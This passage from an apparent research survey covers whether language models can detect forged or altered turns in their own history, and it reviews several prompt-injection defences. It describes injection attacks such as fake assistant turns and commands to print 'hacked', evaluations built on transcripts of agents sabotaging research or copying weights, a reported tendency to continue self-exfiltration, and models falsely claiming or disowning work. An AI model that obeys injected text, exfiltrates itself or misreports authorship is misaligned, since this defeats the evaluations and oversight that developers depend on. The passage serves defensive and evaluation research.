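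With feedback on the shorter lists, Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell to −0.95, which means it called supplied words "internal" more often than its own. A model with no information about the source would score near zero, so Gemma seems to have distinguished the two kinds of word but swapped the labels. Some failures in this test may therefore come from confusion about what "internal" and "external" meant.

The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. In the first experiment, higher confidence went with correct answers. In the second, the confidence ratings for correct and incorrect answers differed by an average of 0.001 points. Llama 3.3 70B was most accurate with feedback on the shorter lists, but there a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one only about 34% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the model being more confident about one kind of word than the other.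 An application that accepted only the confident answers would still have done badly.

### Failure with correct tags

Most of the models did little better than chance at identifying who wrote what in these conversations, even though the role tags were correct and the history was real. A model can therefore confuse what the user told it with what it made up, without any forgery. For example, if it suggests that a guest dislikes coffee, it might later treat the suggestion as something the user said.

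However, correct tags weren't enough to answer the question. The model had to copy each supplied word, so the supplied words and its own both appeared under assistant tags, and only the user's earlier message showed which were which. A question about a whole turn, such as which speaker recommended jasmine tea, may be easier because the tag next to the recommendation identifies the speaker.

The software may also have affected the results by dropping the earliest turns, leaving the models to answer questions about text they no longer had. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models in Ollama, a program for using downloaded models, at its default context limit, and they don't report how long the conversations were. Doubling the number of pairs without feedback changed average accuracy only slightly, which is evidence against this explanation, but we would need token counts to rule it out.

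None of the six is a frontier model, and two are variants of two others. Size alone didn't help, since Llama 4, the largest, performed about as well as much smaller ones on several measures. There appears to be no replication yet on these models or stronger ones. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) covers eleven frontier models, but it tests whether they can report that a user's suggestion influenced their answer. A model could find every supplied word in a transcript and still fail that test.

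## Do models notice when their own history has been altered?

When shown a single text and asked whether they wrote it, most models do only slightly better than chance. A forged turn in a conversation could be easier to catch, because it may conflict with the turns around it or with how the model would normally answer. Researchers have tested this by altering the model's side of a conversation and watching what the model does.

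In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured detection and resistance, two ways a model can react to altered history. (This is a different Wang from the one whose team studied role separation.) A model detects the alteration if, when asked, it says that some of the earlier text came from someone else. It resists if it departs from what the altered text implied, whether or not it mentions the alteration.

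### Questions with stable answers

Wang's team used trivial choices in its fake turns, such as tea or coffee, or a wildflower garden or a manicured lawn. A fake turn in which the model plans a crime would make a poor test, since a model that rejects the plan could be noticing the forgery or just refusing harmful content, as it would no matter who wrote it.

GPT-5 wrote 3,000 of these questions, and about 1,500 were left after the team removed duplicates. The team then put each question to a model in seven different wordings and kept it only if the model gave the same answer every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, 652 questions remained. The team tested both fake texts that agreed with the model's preference and fake texts that opposed it. For example, if the model always picks a wildflower garden over a lawn, a fake text in favour of the lawn opposes its preference.

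| What the team altered | What the model found under its own tags | What the model did next |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A few sentences of thinking that lean towards the lawn and stop mid-sentence | Finished the thinking and answered |
| Start of the answer | About 25 words recommending the lawn, also cut off | Finished the answer |
| Past turn | A complete earlier reply that picks the lawn | Replied to a new message asking for one final answer |

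The paper calls all three "prefills", although the last is an inserted turn. Outsiders can't write into the hidden reasoning of closed models such as Claude, so the team started those models' replies with a visible thinking tag followed by the fake thoughts.

In the main experiment, the tested model had written the fake text itself, in a separate request that told it which side to argue for. This should make the fake text hard for the model to spot.

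After the model responded, the team told it in a final message that someone might have tampered with its earlier text. It had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning. The team asked the same question after unaltered conversations.

### What the models flagged

When the fake text opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 flagged about 35% of the altered reasoning, 35% of the altered openings and 9% of the altered past turns. It never flagged an unaltered conversation. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on altered and unaltered conversations, was therefore about 68% for reasoning and openings and about 55% for past turns.

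Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged more, catching 89% of the altered reasoning and 66% of the altered openings, but it also wrongly flagged up to 4% of its genuine text. Each model had its own set of questions, so these comparisons are rough. Of the other six models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash detected alterations more often than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never answered "not me".

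To test whether those four models could detect any fakes, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite the fake texts in absurd styles. Gemma flagged a third of the texts in pirate dialect and 96% of those in "uwu" speech, a childish internet style with stutters and cute interjections. It could evidently tell that something was wrong when the style was strange enough. DeepSeek flagged none of the pirate texts and 7.5% of the uwu texts, and Qwen did about as badly. A model that claims to have answered an ordinary question in pirate dialect may be answering "me" by default.

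### Flagging without resisting, and resisting without flagging

Across all the models, alterations and directions, the correlation between balanced detection accuracy and the resistance rate was 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Knowing how well a model flagged altered text was therefore almost no help in predicting how often it would resist. The results for Opus 4.5 on opposing text show how often the model did one without the other.

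| Altered text | Flagged it but followed it | Resisted it but didn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Past turn | 4% | 28% |

The kind of alteration probably explains much of this pattern. When the fake text was the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 had to continue from the middle of a sentence praising the lawn. It often completed the argument but, when asked, denied having written the beginning.

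After a fake past turn, Opus 4.5 could begin a new reply, and it often went back to its usual choice without comment. The request for "one final answer" can't explain these reversals, because the model changed its answer only about 1% of the time after a genuine turn.

In one of these conversations, an inserted turn gave the lawn as the answer. Opus 4.5 switched to wildflowers and added, "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued." It had not written that first answer, but when the user asked who did, it said "me".

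The correlation of 0.08 is between averages for whole groups of conversations, so flagging and resisting could still go together within a group. For altered reasoning, the reported figures imply that Opus 4.5 flagged 35% of conversations and resisted in about 69% of those, compared with 38% of the rest.

Resisting may also lead to flagging, because the model was asked about authorship after it had responded. Opus 4.5 once justified answering "not me" by pointing out that the thinking preferred saltwater while the answer chose freshwater. Opus 4.5 had written that answer, so its resistance had created the contradiction.

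### Style affects flagging, preference affects resistance

Four other models reworded the fake texts without changing the arguments, so that the effect of style could be measured separately from that of content. For Opus 4.5, another model's wording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7. If it flagged 20% of texts in its own wording, it would flag about 54% in another model's. Arguing against its preference multiplied the odds by only 1.7. For Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, style also had a larger effect than content. For Gemini 3 Flash, rewording had no measurable effect, but arguing against its preference multiplied the odds by 3.7.

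Resistance showed a different pattern. Opposing the preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32, depending on the model, and rewording made little difference.

The resistance result follows partly from how the team defined resistance. A model that likes wildflowers has no reason to argue with a text that praises them, so it will rarely resist text it agrees with. But the model's preferences also affected how often it resisted texts that opposed them. When the team brought back questions on which Opus 4.5 had been less consistent, the model resisted much less often on those questions, while its detection rate hardly changed.

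A model can resist an inserted paragraph without judging who wrote it. If wildflowers are still its most likely conclusion after it reads a paragraph favoring lawns, it will choose wildflowers no matter who wrote the paragraph. To flag the paragraph as inserted, the model has to judge who wrote it, and the phrasing is better evidence of that than the preference for lawns.

The gap widened when the team tried 331 more serious questions about ethics and an AI's own conduct, such as whether it is acceptable to wake a niece for school. Opus 4.5's resistance to altered reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced detection accuracy fell from 67% to 53%.

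After an inserted turn condemned waking the niece, Opus 4.5 gave its usual answer and said that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree." Wang and colleagues examined 493 cases in which a model resisted the inserted text on these questions. The model almost never said that the text wasn't its own. Instead, it blamed the question or treated the fake text as its own mistake.

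### Better forgeries

Giving each model five of its own genuine answers to imitate when it wrote the fake texts made the forgeries much harder to detect. Opus 4.5's detection rate dropped from 34% to 6% for altered reasoning, from 35% to 0% for openings, and from 9% to 0% for past turns. Sonnet 4.5's rate for altered reasoning fell from 89% to 4%.

The same model wrote the fake texts with and without the samples, so the change had to come from how it wrote. Telling a model to argue for a given side seems to alter its style enough to leave clues, most of which the samples remove. This agrees with the earlier argument that nobody can detect a forgery whose words are as likely as the model's own.

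The team also let Opus 4.5 explain its verdicts and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort the explanations. For openings, 77% of the explanations mentioned an unfamiliar voice and 57% mentioned content Claude wouldn't normally produce, such as a claim to enjoy the taste of chewy sweets. For past turns, 69% mentioned the voice and half mentioned a contradiction between the earlier turn and the final answer.

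For altered reasoning, 97% of the explanations cited an odd structure, mainly the visible thinking tag. That makes the result hard to apply to hidden reasoning, which doesn't appear in the reply. But the tag may not be the whole cause, because the unaltered answers in the paper's sample transcripts for this part of the test contain the same tag, and Opus 4.5 didn't flag unaltered answers. Explanations can also be wrong about what caused a verdict, as the cache experiments on Llama showed.

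### Asking in a different way

The wording of the final question greatly changed the results. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on opposing altered reasoning rose from 72% (67.6% in the paper's main text) to 96%. Under the strongest prompting, it flagged 95% of altered reasoning. Its accuracy on past turns rose from near chance to about 70%, either when it could reason or when the question explained how such forgeries work and what signs to look for.

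By contrast, Opus 4.5's accuracy fell for all three kinds of alteration when the team asked only whether it had written every word of its earlier turns, without mentioning tampering.

Warning the model at the start of the conversation also helped. For opposing text, the warning raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But with the warning, Opus 4.5 also abandoned its genuine earlier answer in 12% of the unaltered past-turn conversations, up from 1%, even though it had been told in the warning not to second-guess itself on every turn.

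### Editing the real reasoning

Researchers can write directly into the reasoning of open models without a visible tag. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, using questions from science, general knowledge and competition mathematics. The team altered the reasoning in half of the cases and told the models that it might have been altered.

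Most results were only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. In some tests the team deleted the whole second half of a model's reasoning, and most results on the science and general-knowledge questions were still statistically indistinguishable from guessing. In early trials without a warning, the models did no better than chance.

The models found it equally hard to locate an edit. Napa's team told them that one step in the reasoning had been altered and what kind of change it was. On general-knowledge questions, every model located a deleted or paraphrased step less than 10% of the time. They found an irrelevant inserted step 43% to 90% of the time, but an attentive reader could spot such a step without knowing who wrote the rest.

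Napa and colleagues also asked models to spot edits in another model's reasoning, and the models did about as well as with their own. The team takes this as strong evidence that the models notice oddities in general and don't recognise their own way of reasoning. But the test shown in the main text had only 200 questions, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

This work follows up an informal 2025 study by Cywiński and colleagues. According to Napa and colleagues, that study found DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b rarely flagged edits to their reasoning on mathematics problems, but were more likely to detect edits that affected a decision or contradicted their instructions.

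The large gap between these results and the 95% for Opus 4.5 could have several causes. The Claude models may be better at the task, and the visible tag may have helped them. A few sentences about gardens may also be easier to judge than a long calculation, because reasoning on hard problems often contains detours and repetition that make a missing step hard to notice. Nobody has run the two tests on the same models.

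### Coding runs and everyday chats

The preference questions are artificial, so Wang and colleagues also tested longer conversations in which nothing harmful happened. Six models each fixed real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark, and took part in everyday chats and office-style tasks with a model playing the user. Each model then read transcripts of its own work and of other models' work and said whether it had written each one.

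The same model's score could change completely between settings. The basic question below asked whether the model had generated the earlier messages. The detailed question explained how people insert text and listed warning signs.

| Balanced accuracy | Coding, basic question | Coding, detailed question | Chats, basic question | Chats, detailed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 77% | 52% | 52% |
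| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 86% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 58% | 74% | 73% |

Opus 4.5 could pick out its own coding runs but not its own chats, and GPT-5.2 did the reverse. If either model had a general ability to recognise its own work, it should have done reasonably well at both.

Asking the models to reason first didn't help consistently either. On the coding runs, asking for careful reasoning raised Opus 4.6 from 54% to 78% but lowered Opus 4.5 from 80% to 52%. The Claude models also had an easier test in one respect. When scoring each Claude model, the team left out transcripts by other Claude models because sibling models write so much alike.

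GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had fixed the bug, whoever had produced it. This resembles the habit of claiming the better of two texts. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process."

Opus 4.6, by contrast, disowned nearly every coding run in the team's breakdown by success, including most of the successful ones it had produced itself. It can't have done this with every wording of the question, because to reach 86% with the detailed question, it must have claimed at least 72% of its own runs. Its blanket denials seem to be a response to a particular question, and they would have made it look like an excellent detector in any test that contained only forgeries.

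### Hidden tags

A fault in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software used for the tests, provided another clue. When GPT-5.2 wrote a message, Inspect stored the message's ID, a string of letters and digits, with it. When Inspect later reloaded the transcript and sent it to another company's model, it could add that ID to the end of the message inside a tag.

People who read the transcript in Inspect's viewer couldn't see the tag, but the tested model could. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tag in some of its explanations, and wrote in one that it wouldn't put hidden tracking data in its replies. That inference is sensible, but it concerns what the software normally does and doesn't involve the model recognising its own writing.

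On the chat transcripts, Opus 4.5's attribution rate, presumably the share it disowned, was 10% without the tags and 34% with them. The paper's figures for the other datasets contradict one another, so the size of the effect there is unclear. Anyone running such a test has to check the raw text the model receives, since a viewer may omit the part that reveals the answer.

### The 88% figure

In another test, the team took 500 synthetic transcripts of serious misconduct, in which an AI agent, for example, sabotages research or copies a model's weights without permission. They cut each transcript off just before a harmful step in its last quarter, had the tested model continue, and then asked it whether it had generated the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" 88% of the time.

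That answer was always correct, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the transcripts. A model that denies all misconduct, real or fake, could also score 88%. Testing whether Opus 4.5 could tell real transcripts from fake ones would also have required genuine transcripts of its own misconduct, which Wang and colleagues say are difficult to obtain.

Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 44%, or ½ (88% + 0%), if it also disowned every genuine case, to 94%, or ½ (88% + 100%), if it acknowledged every one. The experiment doesn't show where in that range it falls. The results on ordinary coding runs are a reason for caution, because Opus 4.6 often denied its own work in them.

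### Finding the odd turn out

In its last experiment, the team gave 14 models the same conversations, so that differences in the material couldn't explain differences in the scores. The team started with 198 conversations from two public collections. In most versions, it replaced one assistant turn with text from another model, such as GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 8B. The tested model then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the turn was to have come from a different source than the other assistant turns.

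The score was again AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.80, which means it rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one in four out of five pairs. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.76, Opus 4.5 0.75 and GPT-5.2 0.66.

Three older GPT models scored below 0.5. GPT-4.1 Mini scored lowest, at 0.34, and usually judged the original turn more suspicious than the replacement. The replacements were often more polished than the casual turns around them, and these models may have treated polish as a sign that a turn was genuine.

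None of the tested models had written the original conversations, so the test measures whether a model can find a turn that doesn't match the turns around it. That ability would help a model catch a single forged turn in a long genuine chat, but not if the forger had replaced every turn.

The best detectors were poor at marking which sentences had changed. Opus 4.6 had an F1 score of 0.12, while GPT-4o-mini, one of the three models that scored below 0.5 on detection, had 0.55. The scoring may exaggerate the difference. In one case, a whole turn of 13 sentences had been replaced, and Claude Sonnet 4 marked only the one it found oddest. The other 12 counted as misses, even though the model had correctly said that the turn came from somewhere else.

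### Speaking up without a question

In all of these tests, the researchers asked about authorship. In another part of the experiment, they instead had the models continue the same conversations after a user wrote, "Please continue helping me with this task." Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned tampering, each in fewer than 1% of its replies.

Models usually didn't comment even when the replacement was absurd. In a conversation about a Holocaust denier, the team replaced one assistant turn with an apology for not knowing the programming tool LangChain. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100 out of 100. When it only had to continue the conversation, it replied to the rest as if the turn weren't there. Silence is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed a change, because it may not mention a strange old message if doing so doesn't seem helpful for answering the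 user.

In one of the rare exceptions, earlier assistant turns boasted about committing fraud, and Opus 4.5 said that it wouldn't say such things. As with the 88%, this could be a judgement about its character as much as about who wrote the turns.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested unprompted reactions more harshly, by changing a model's words while it was still writing. Whenever one of 19 open models produced the word "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe" and let the model continue. Each model answered 100 factual questions with 101 different substitutes.

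A jury of three of the 19 tested models then sorted the replies. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies remarked on an odd word, but fewer than 0.1% of all replies said that a word had been replaced. The other remarks gave different explanations. Qwen 2.5 72B apologised for a slip it hadn't made, Gemma 3 27B claimed it had been trying to be playful, and Qwen 2.5 14B blamed the user for a typo.

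All 19 models showed higher surprisal in the words after a swap. Cetoli describes this as the model registering the intervention internally. But any odd word makes the text after it harder to predict, whatever the word's source, so the rise doesn't show that a model registered interference in particular.

The set-up also made it hard for the models to report accurately, because the software kept replacing "the" while they tried to comment. Between 62% and 97% of the replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the substitute word. One Qwen model wrote, "Lantern is replaced with lantern." It may have been trying to name the missing word, which the software then replaced again. No model tested had more than 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to frontier models.

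### Why this matters for evaluations

To test how a model would behave in situations that rarely arise naturally, developers often write the beginning of such a situation into the model's side of the conversation. The 500 misconduct transcripts came from a test of this kind. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

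Newer models may stop the misconduct because they are better behaved, or because they recognise that the earlier actions weren't their own. A model that stops for the second reason might still continue misconduct it had started itself, and developers would then overestimate how safe it is.

Some evidence suggests that a model's beliefs about its past actions affect what it does next. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model. In it, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to copy itself out of the company's control once it believed it had started one.

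To pass this kind of test every time, a misaligned model would have to tell its own turns from fake ones very reliably, so that it could object to the fake histories and never expose itself in a real one. The rates for past turns in the preference test fall far short of that. But even partial detection can distort a score, and nobody knows how much of the 94% it explains.

Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure and report detection and resistance separately. A model that returns to good behaviour without flagging the fake turn gives better evidence about its conduct than one that stops and says the turn isn't its own. However, models rarely flag fake turns unprompted, so some that don't flag the turn may still have noticed it.

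Evaluators can also make the fake turns more convincing by basing them on the model's real replies. In the preference test, Opus 4.5 almost never detected fakes made this way. It also resisted them somewhat less, so a model that resists a crude fake may go along with a more convincing one.

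## Can the source of each token be built into the model?

The role tag comes at the start of a message, so a model has to connect each later word to it by itself, and the role probes suggest that models do this poorly. Several teams have therefore tried to mark every word with its source. They wanted to stop prompt injection, so most of their tests measure how often a model obeys a command hidden in a document. A method can do well on such a test without helping a model tell who wrote an earlier reply.

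### Marks in the text

The weakest methods leave the model alone and change the text it reads. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three of them:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after a document, and the system message tells the model to obey nothing in between.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a rare character, so "lemon cake recipe" becomes "lemon^cake^recipe".
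- Encoding converts the document into a scheme such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

A Microsoft team tested delimiters, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 artificial documents, each containing a command to forget earlier instructions and reply with a single keyword. With no defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed 50% to 60% of the commands when summarising the documents. Delimiters cut that rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. However, GPT-3.5 made mistakes when decoding the text, so encoding made it much worse at ordinary tasks, while GPT-4 handled encoded text well. Both models date from 2023 or earlier.

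Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters, because an attacker who learns which symbols the application uses can type them too. Datamarking is harder to fake if the application picks a character that never occurs in normal text and deletes it from all incoming text.

A later study of Google's models, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), describes a version of marking for email that inserts a special token every eight characters. The researchers found that it worked mainly by breaking the attacker's trigger phrases into unusual tokens, which made the model less likely to act on them. This suggests that marking may not work by helping the model identify where text came from. The researchers also expected the method to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

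Marking could weaken a pasted turn in the same way, by making it sound less like an assistant. But the application can't tell which part of a user's message is the fake turn, so it would have to mark the whole message, which would garble the user's real questions too.

### A label added to each token

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, put the mark in the model's input instead of the text. The list of numbers that stands for a token before the first layer, called its embedding, is normally the same wherever the token appears. Wu and colleagues add a second list that depends on the source:

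eᵢ = E_tok[xᵢ] + E_seg[hᵢ]

Here xᵢ is the token and hᵢ is its segment: 0 for system, 1 for user, 2 for data and 3 for the model's output. If the embedding of "tea" were (0.4, −0.2) and the list for data were (0.1, 0.3), "tea" in a web page would enter the model as (0.5, 0.1). The application supplies hᵢ separately from the text, so nobody can change it by typing. Fine-tuning sets the four new lists along with the model's other weights. They add only 16,384 weights to a model whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers.

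In one test, the team used something very like a pasted turn. They added a fake model reply to the end of a document, followed by a fake user message with the command to print "hacked". In a harder version, they put this text at both the beginning and the end. The table shows how often Llama 2 13B resisted in 208 cases.

| How the application marks the parts | Harmless training data, fake turn at the end | Harmless training data, fake turns at both ends | Training data with attacks, fake turn at the end | Training data with attacks, fake turns at both ends |
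|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 4.8% | 1.9% | 70.2% | 85.6% |
| Special delimiter tokens | 7.2% | 13.0% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Segment embeddings | 40.4% | 34.1% | 100% | 99.5% |

Segment embeddings helped a lot when the training data contained no attacks, but adding attacks to the training data helped even more. Some of those training examples contained a fake reply followed by a new command, and the model learned to carry on with the original task. After that training, delimiters alone stopped every attack placed at the end of a document.

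Wu and colleagues gave the model's output its own segment partly because earlier replies can contain instructions that matter later in a conversation. But every conversation in their training and tests ended after one reply, so the output label marked only the answer the model was writing, never an earlier turn.

### Rotating the embeddings

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data by 90 degrees and leaves those of instructions unchanged. It splits each data embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The embedding of "tea" above stays (0.4, −0.2) in an instruction and becomes (0.2, 0.4) in a document. The rotation adds no weights, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn what it means.

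The team fine-tuned six models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions that contained no attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models with delimiters and a written explanation of which part was data. They then put an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scored well if it obeyed the instruction in the instruction part but not in the data part. Rotation raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over delimiters.

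Resistance to attacks improved less evenly. On one set of injected commands, the average attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. It fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B, but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B.

Zverev and colleagues also tested segment embeddings and found that on average they were little or no better than delimiters, which conflicts with the earlier result. On Llama 2 13B, Wu and colleagues measured a gain of about 16 points over delimiters across four kinds of attack, while Zverev and colleagues found a gain of about one point on a similar test. The two teams used different versions of the training data, but nobody has established whether that explains the gap.

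The weak result may be due to the added list fading as the layers process the text. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a probe perfectly separated instructions from data right after the embedding step with either method. In later layers, its accuracy on the model with segment embeddings fell to roughly that of the model with delimiters, while its accuracy on the rotated model stayed higher.

The team also checked that the model used the rotation. They gave hidden commands in the data the same unrotated embeddings as instructions, without changing the wording. The model then obeyed the commands almost twice as often, so the rotation itself was affecting its behaviour.

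ASIDE has only two labels, however, one for instructions to carry out and one for documents to process, and neither suits an earlier reply. Zverev and colleagues say that more rotations could represent more roles, but they leave that and longer conversations to future work.

### Repeating the label at every layer

If a label fades on its way through the network, one remedy is to keep adding it. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, do this before every layer and once more after the last:

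x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + Sⱼ[kᵢ]

Here xᵢⱼ is the list of numbers for token i as it enters layer j, kᵢ is the token's label, and Sⱼ is that layer's own table of label vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, three labels at 33 places add about 400,000 weights, or 0.005% of the total.

When models were trained on attacks, all three methods in the comparison (delimiters, segment embeddings and the repeated label) stopped nearly every handwritten attack, including fake replies. But these attacks were weak to begin with, and the fake replies succeeded only 3.8% of the time against models without that training.

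For a harder test, Kariyappa and Suh assumed an attacker with access to the model's weights. A search program called GCG repeatedly adjusts 100 tokens in front of the command to make the model more likely to obey. The table shows how often this succeeded against models trained to prefer the correct answer over the attacker's.

| Model | Delimiters | Segment embeddings | Label at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
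| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Kariyappa and Suh report that attack success rates were 1.6 to 9.2 times lower with their method than with the next-best one, although their figures for Llama 3.1 8B give a factor of only 1.4. They tested only single exchanges and offer no formal guarantee.

The labels also rank sources by authority, with system and user instructions first, then data, then the model's own responses. This makes sense when the only response is the one the model is writing. In a longer chat with the same labels, a fake reply pasted into a user's message would outrank the model's real one.

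### The Provenance-Aware Transformer

In the designs above, the label changes the numbers that represent a token, and the model has to learn what to do with the change. Zhang and colleagues also let the label directly control how much one token attends to another. The application labels each token with one of four numbers, which they call rings.

| Ring | Source | How the model should treat the text |
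|---|---|---|
| 0 | System message | Follow it without exception |
| 1 | The assistant's own earlier tokens | Build on it |
| 2 | User and other trusted content | Use it as normal context for the task |
| 3 | Untrusted outside content | Suppress it, whatever its wording |

The label first enters through an origin embedding, which works much like a segment embedding:

xᵢ = E_tok[tᵢ] + α · E_org[rᵢ]

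Here tᵢ is the token, rᵢ is its ring and α is a single number that starts at 0.1 and changes during training. Adjusting α is meant to keep the label from becoming too small relative to the token's part. The next step in the network rescales the whole list to a standard size, so only the relative sizes of the two parts matter. If training doubles the size of the token's part, the label's relative size halves, and a larger α can restore it. Training could instead enlarge the label's embedding, but Zhang and colleagues found it easier to adjust one number.

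### The attention bias

The main defence is an extra term in the attention score:

aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + b(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The first part is the standard score for positions i and j. The bias b(rᵢ, rⱼ) comes from a four-by-four table with one entry for each combination of rings. The model uses the same table throughout the network.

Suppose the model is writing a reply, and two earlier tokens have equal scores. One is "jasmine" from the user's message and the other is "beer" from a web page. Without the bias, each gets 50% of the attention. If b(1, 3) is −4, the share for "beer" becomes

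e⁻⁴ / (1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.018 / 1.018 ≈ 1.8%.

A long web page can partly offset this through its length. With the same bias and equal scores, 1,000 tokens from a web page would still get about 65% of the attention if the only other tokens were ten from the user. A bias of −10 would cut the web page's share to about 0.5%. Zhang and colleagues start with a strongly negative bias, whose value they don't state, and let training adjust it.

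They call the result a "physical-level separation" between sources, but a finite bias never reduces attention to exactly zero. Pant and colleagues exclude hard masks from their inseparability theorem because these masks block all attention to untrusted text.

At the start of the training stage that teaches suppression, two of the table's 16 entries are negative and the rest are zero. One negative entry reduces attention from the assistant's tokens to untrusted text. The other reduces attention from the user's tokens to that text, because the web page's content could otherwise reach the assistant through a later user message.

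When the model writes a reply, the bias b(1, 1) applies to its own earlier words and b(1, 2) to the user's. Both start at zero, and Zhang and colleagues say that permitted pairs such as b(1, 2) stay near zero. The bias therefore does little or nothing to help the model tell a genuine turn from a pasted one, so the model has to rely on the origin embeddings.

### Two stages of training

Zhang and colleagues start from existing models and fine-tune them in two stages. The first uses 105,000 examples of conversation, exam questions, arithmetic and programming to teach the model what the labels mean. It also adds two penalties. In these formulas, e₀ and e₂ are the origin embeddings for the system and the user:

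L_orth = [e₀ · e₂ / (‖e₀‖ ‖e₂‖)]²

L_auth = max(0, ‖e₂‖ − ‖e₀‖ + m)

The first penalty is zero when the two embeddings are at right angles, so it pushes them apart. The second keeps the system's embedding longer than the user's by at least a margin m. Neither penalty involves e₁, the embedding for the assistant's own tokens, so nothing explicitly pushes it away from the user's.

The second stage teaches the model to ignore untrusted text. It uses 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contain a hidden command. The team inserted each command at a random point in a trusted passage and labeled only the command as untrusted. The model had to answer as if the command weren't there.

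Claude wrote many of the correct answers for this stage, and the replies in the first stage came from public data sets. Llama and the other models therefore learned the label for "the assistant's own tokens" largely from text they had not written. This training links the label to the assistant's place in a conversation, regardless of who wrote the text there.

### Results on four test sets

The team compared the full design with an undefended model and with one that had the same fine-tuning but no labels. For Llama 3 8B, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

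| Test set | No defence | Fine-tuning without labels | Provenance-Aware Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, similar to the training data | 32.5% | 0.80% | 0.69% |
| PI-Attack, classification tasks | 21.3% | 2.32% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel, classification tasks | 24.1% | 8.62% | 0% |
| Math-Tutor, mathematics problems | 17.2% | 0.33% | 0% |

Fine-tuning alone produced most of the improvement. The labels helped mainly on attacks unlike those in training. They helped most for Mistral 7B on PI-Attack, where attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time without labels and 0.03% with them.

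Two attacks that used full access to Llama's weights also mostly failed against the full design. GCG succeeded 50.7% of the time against the undefended model, 3.2% after fine-tuning without labels and 1.4% with the full design. For a similar method called NeuralExec, the rates were 48.4%, 19.7% and 1.6%. (The paper's text gives 0.87% for the last figure.) Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can change the words of a command but not its label.

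The rates near zero depend on very precise labels. In the training data and the matching SEP test, the untrusted label covered only the hidden command. A real application doesn't know where the command is, so it would usually have to label a whole web page as untrusted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model would then suppress the useful parts of the page too. A program that deleted all text with the untrusted label would also bring the success rate to zero.

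It is therefore important to know whether the model can answer questions about an untrusted page without obeying instructions in it. The team's test of general ability doesn't cover this. It used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open-ended requests, and another model judged whether each answer was better than the original model's. A score of 50% means the two models were judged equally good.

| Model | Both stages | First stage only | Second stage only |
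|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 49.5% | 56.1% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8% | 65.6% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.9% | 62.1% | 29.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.7% | 56.5% | 17.8% |

The second stage alone stopped the attacks, but it made the models much worse at ordinary requests. With both stages, three of the four models did about as well as the originals or better, and Mistral did worse.

The team also switched off the attention bias in the finished models but kept the origin embeddings. Attacks on Llama then succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, far more often than on the undefended model. The embeddings evidently weren't enough to protect these models, but the models had trained with the bias in place, so they had little need to learn to use the embeddings. A model trained with embeddings alone might do better.

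### Can labels expose a pasted turn?

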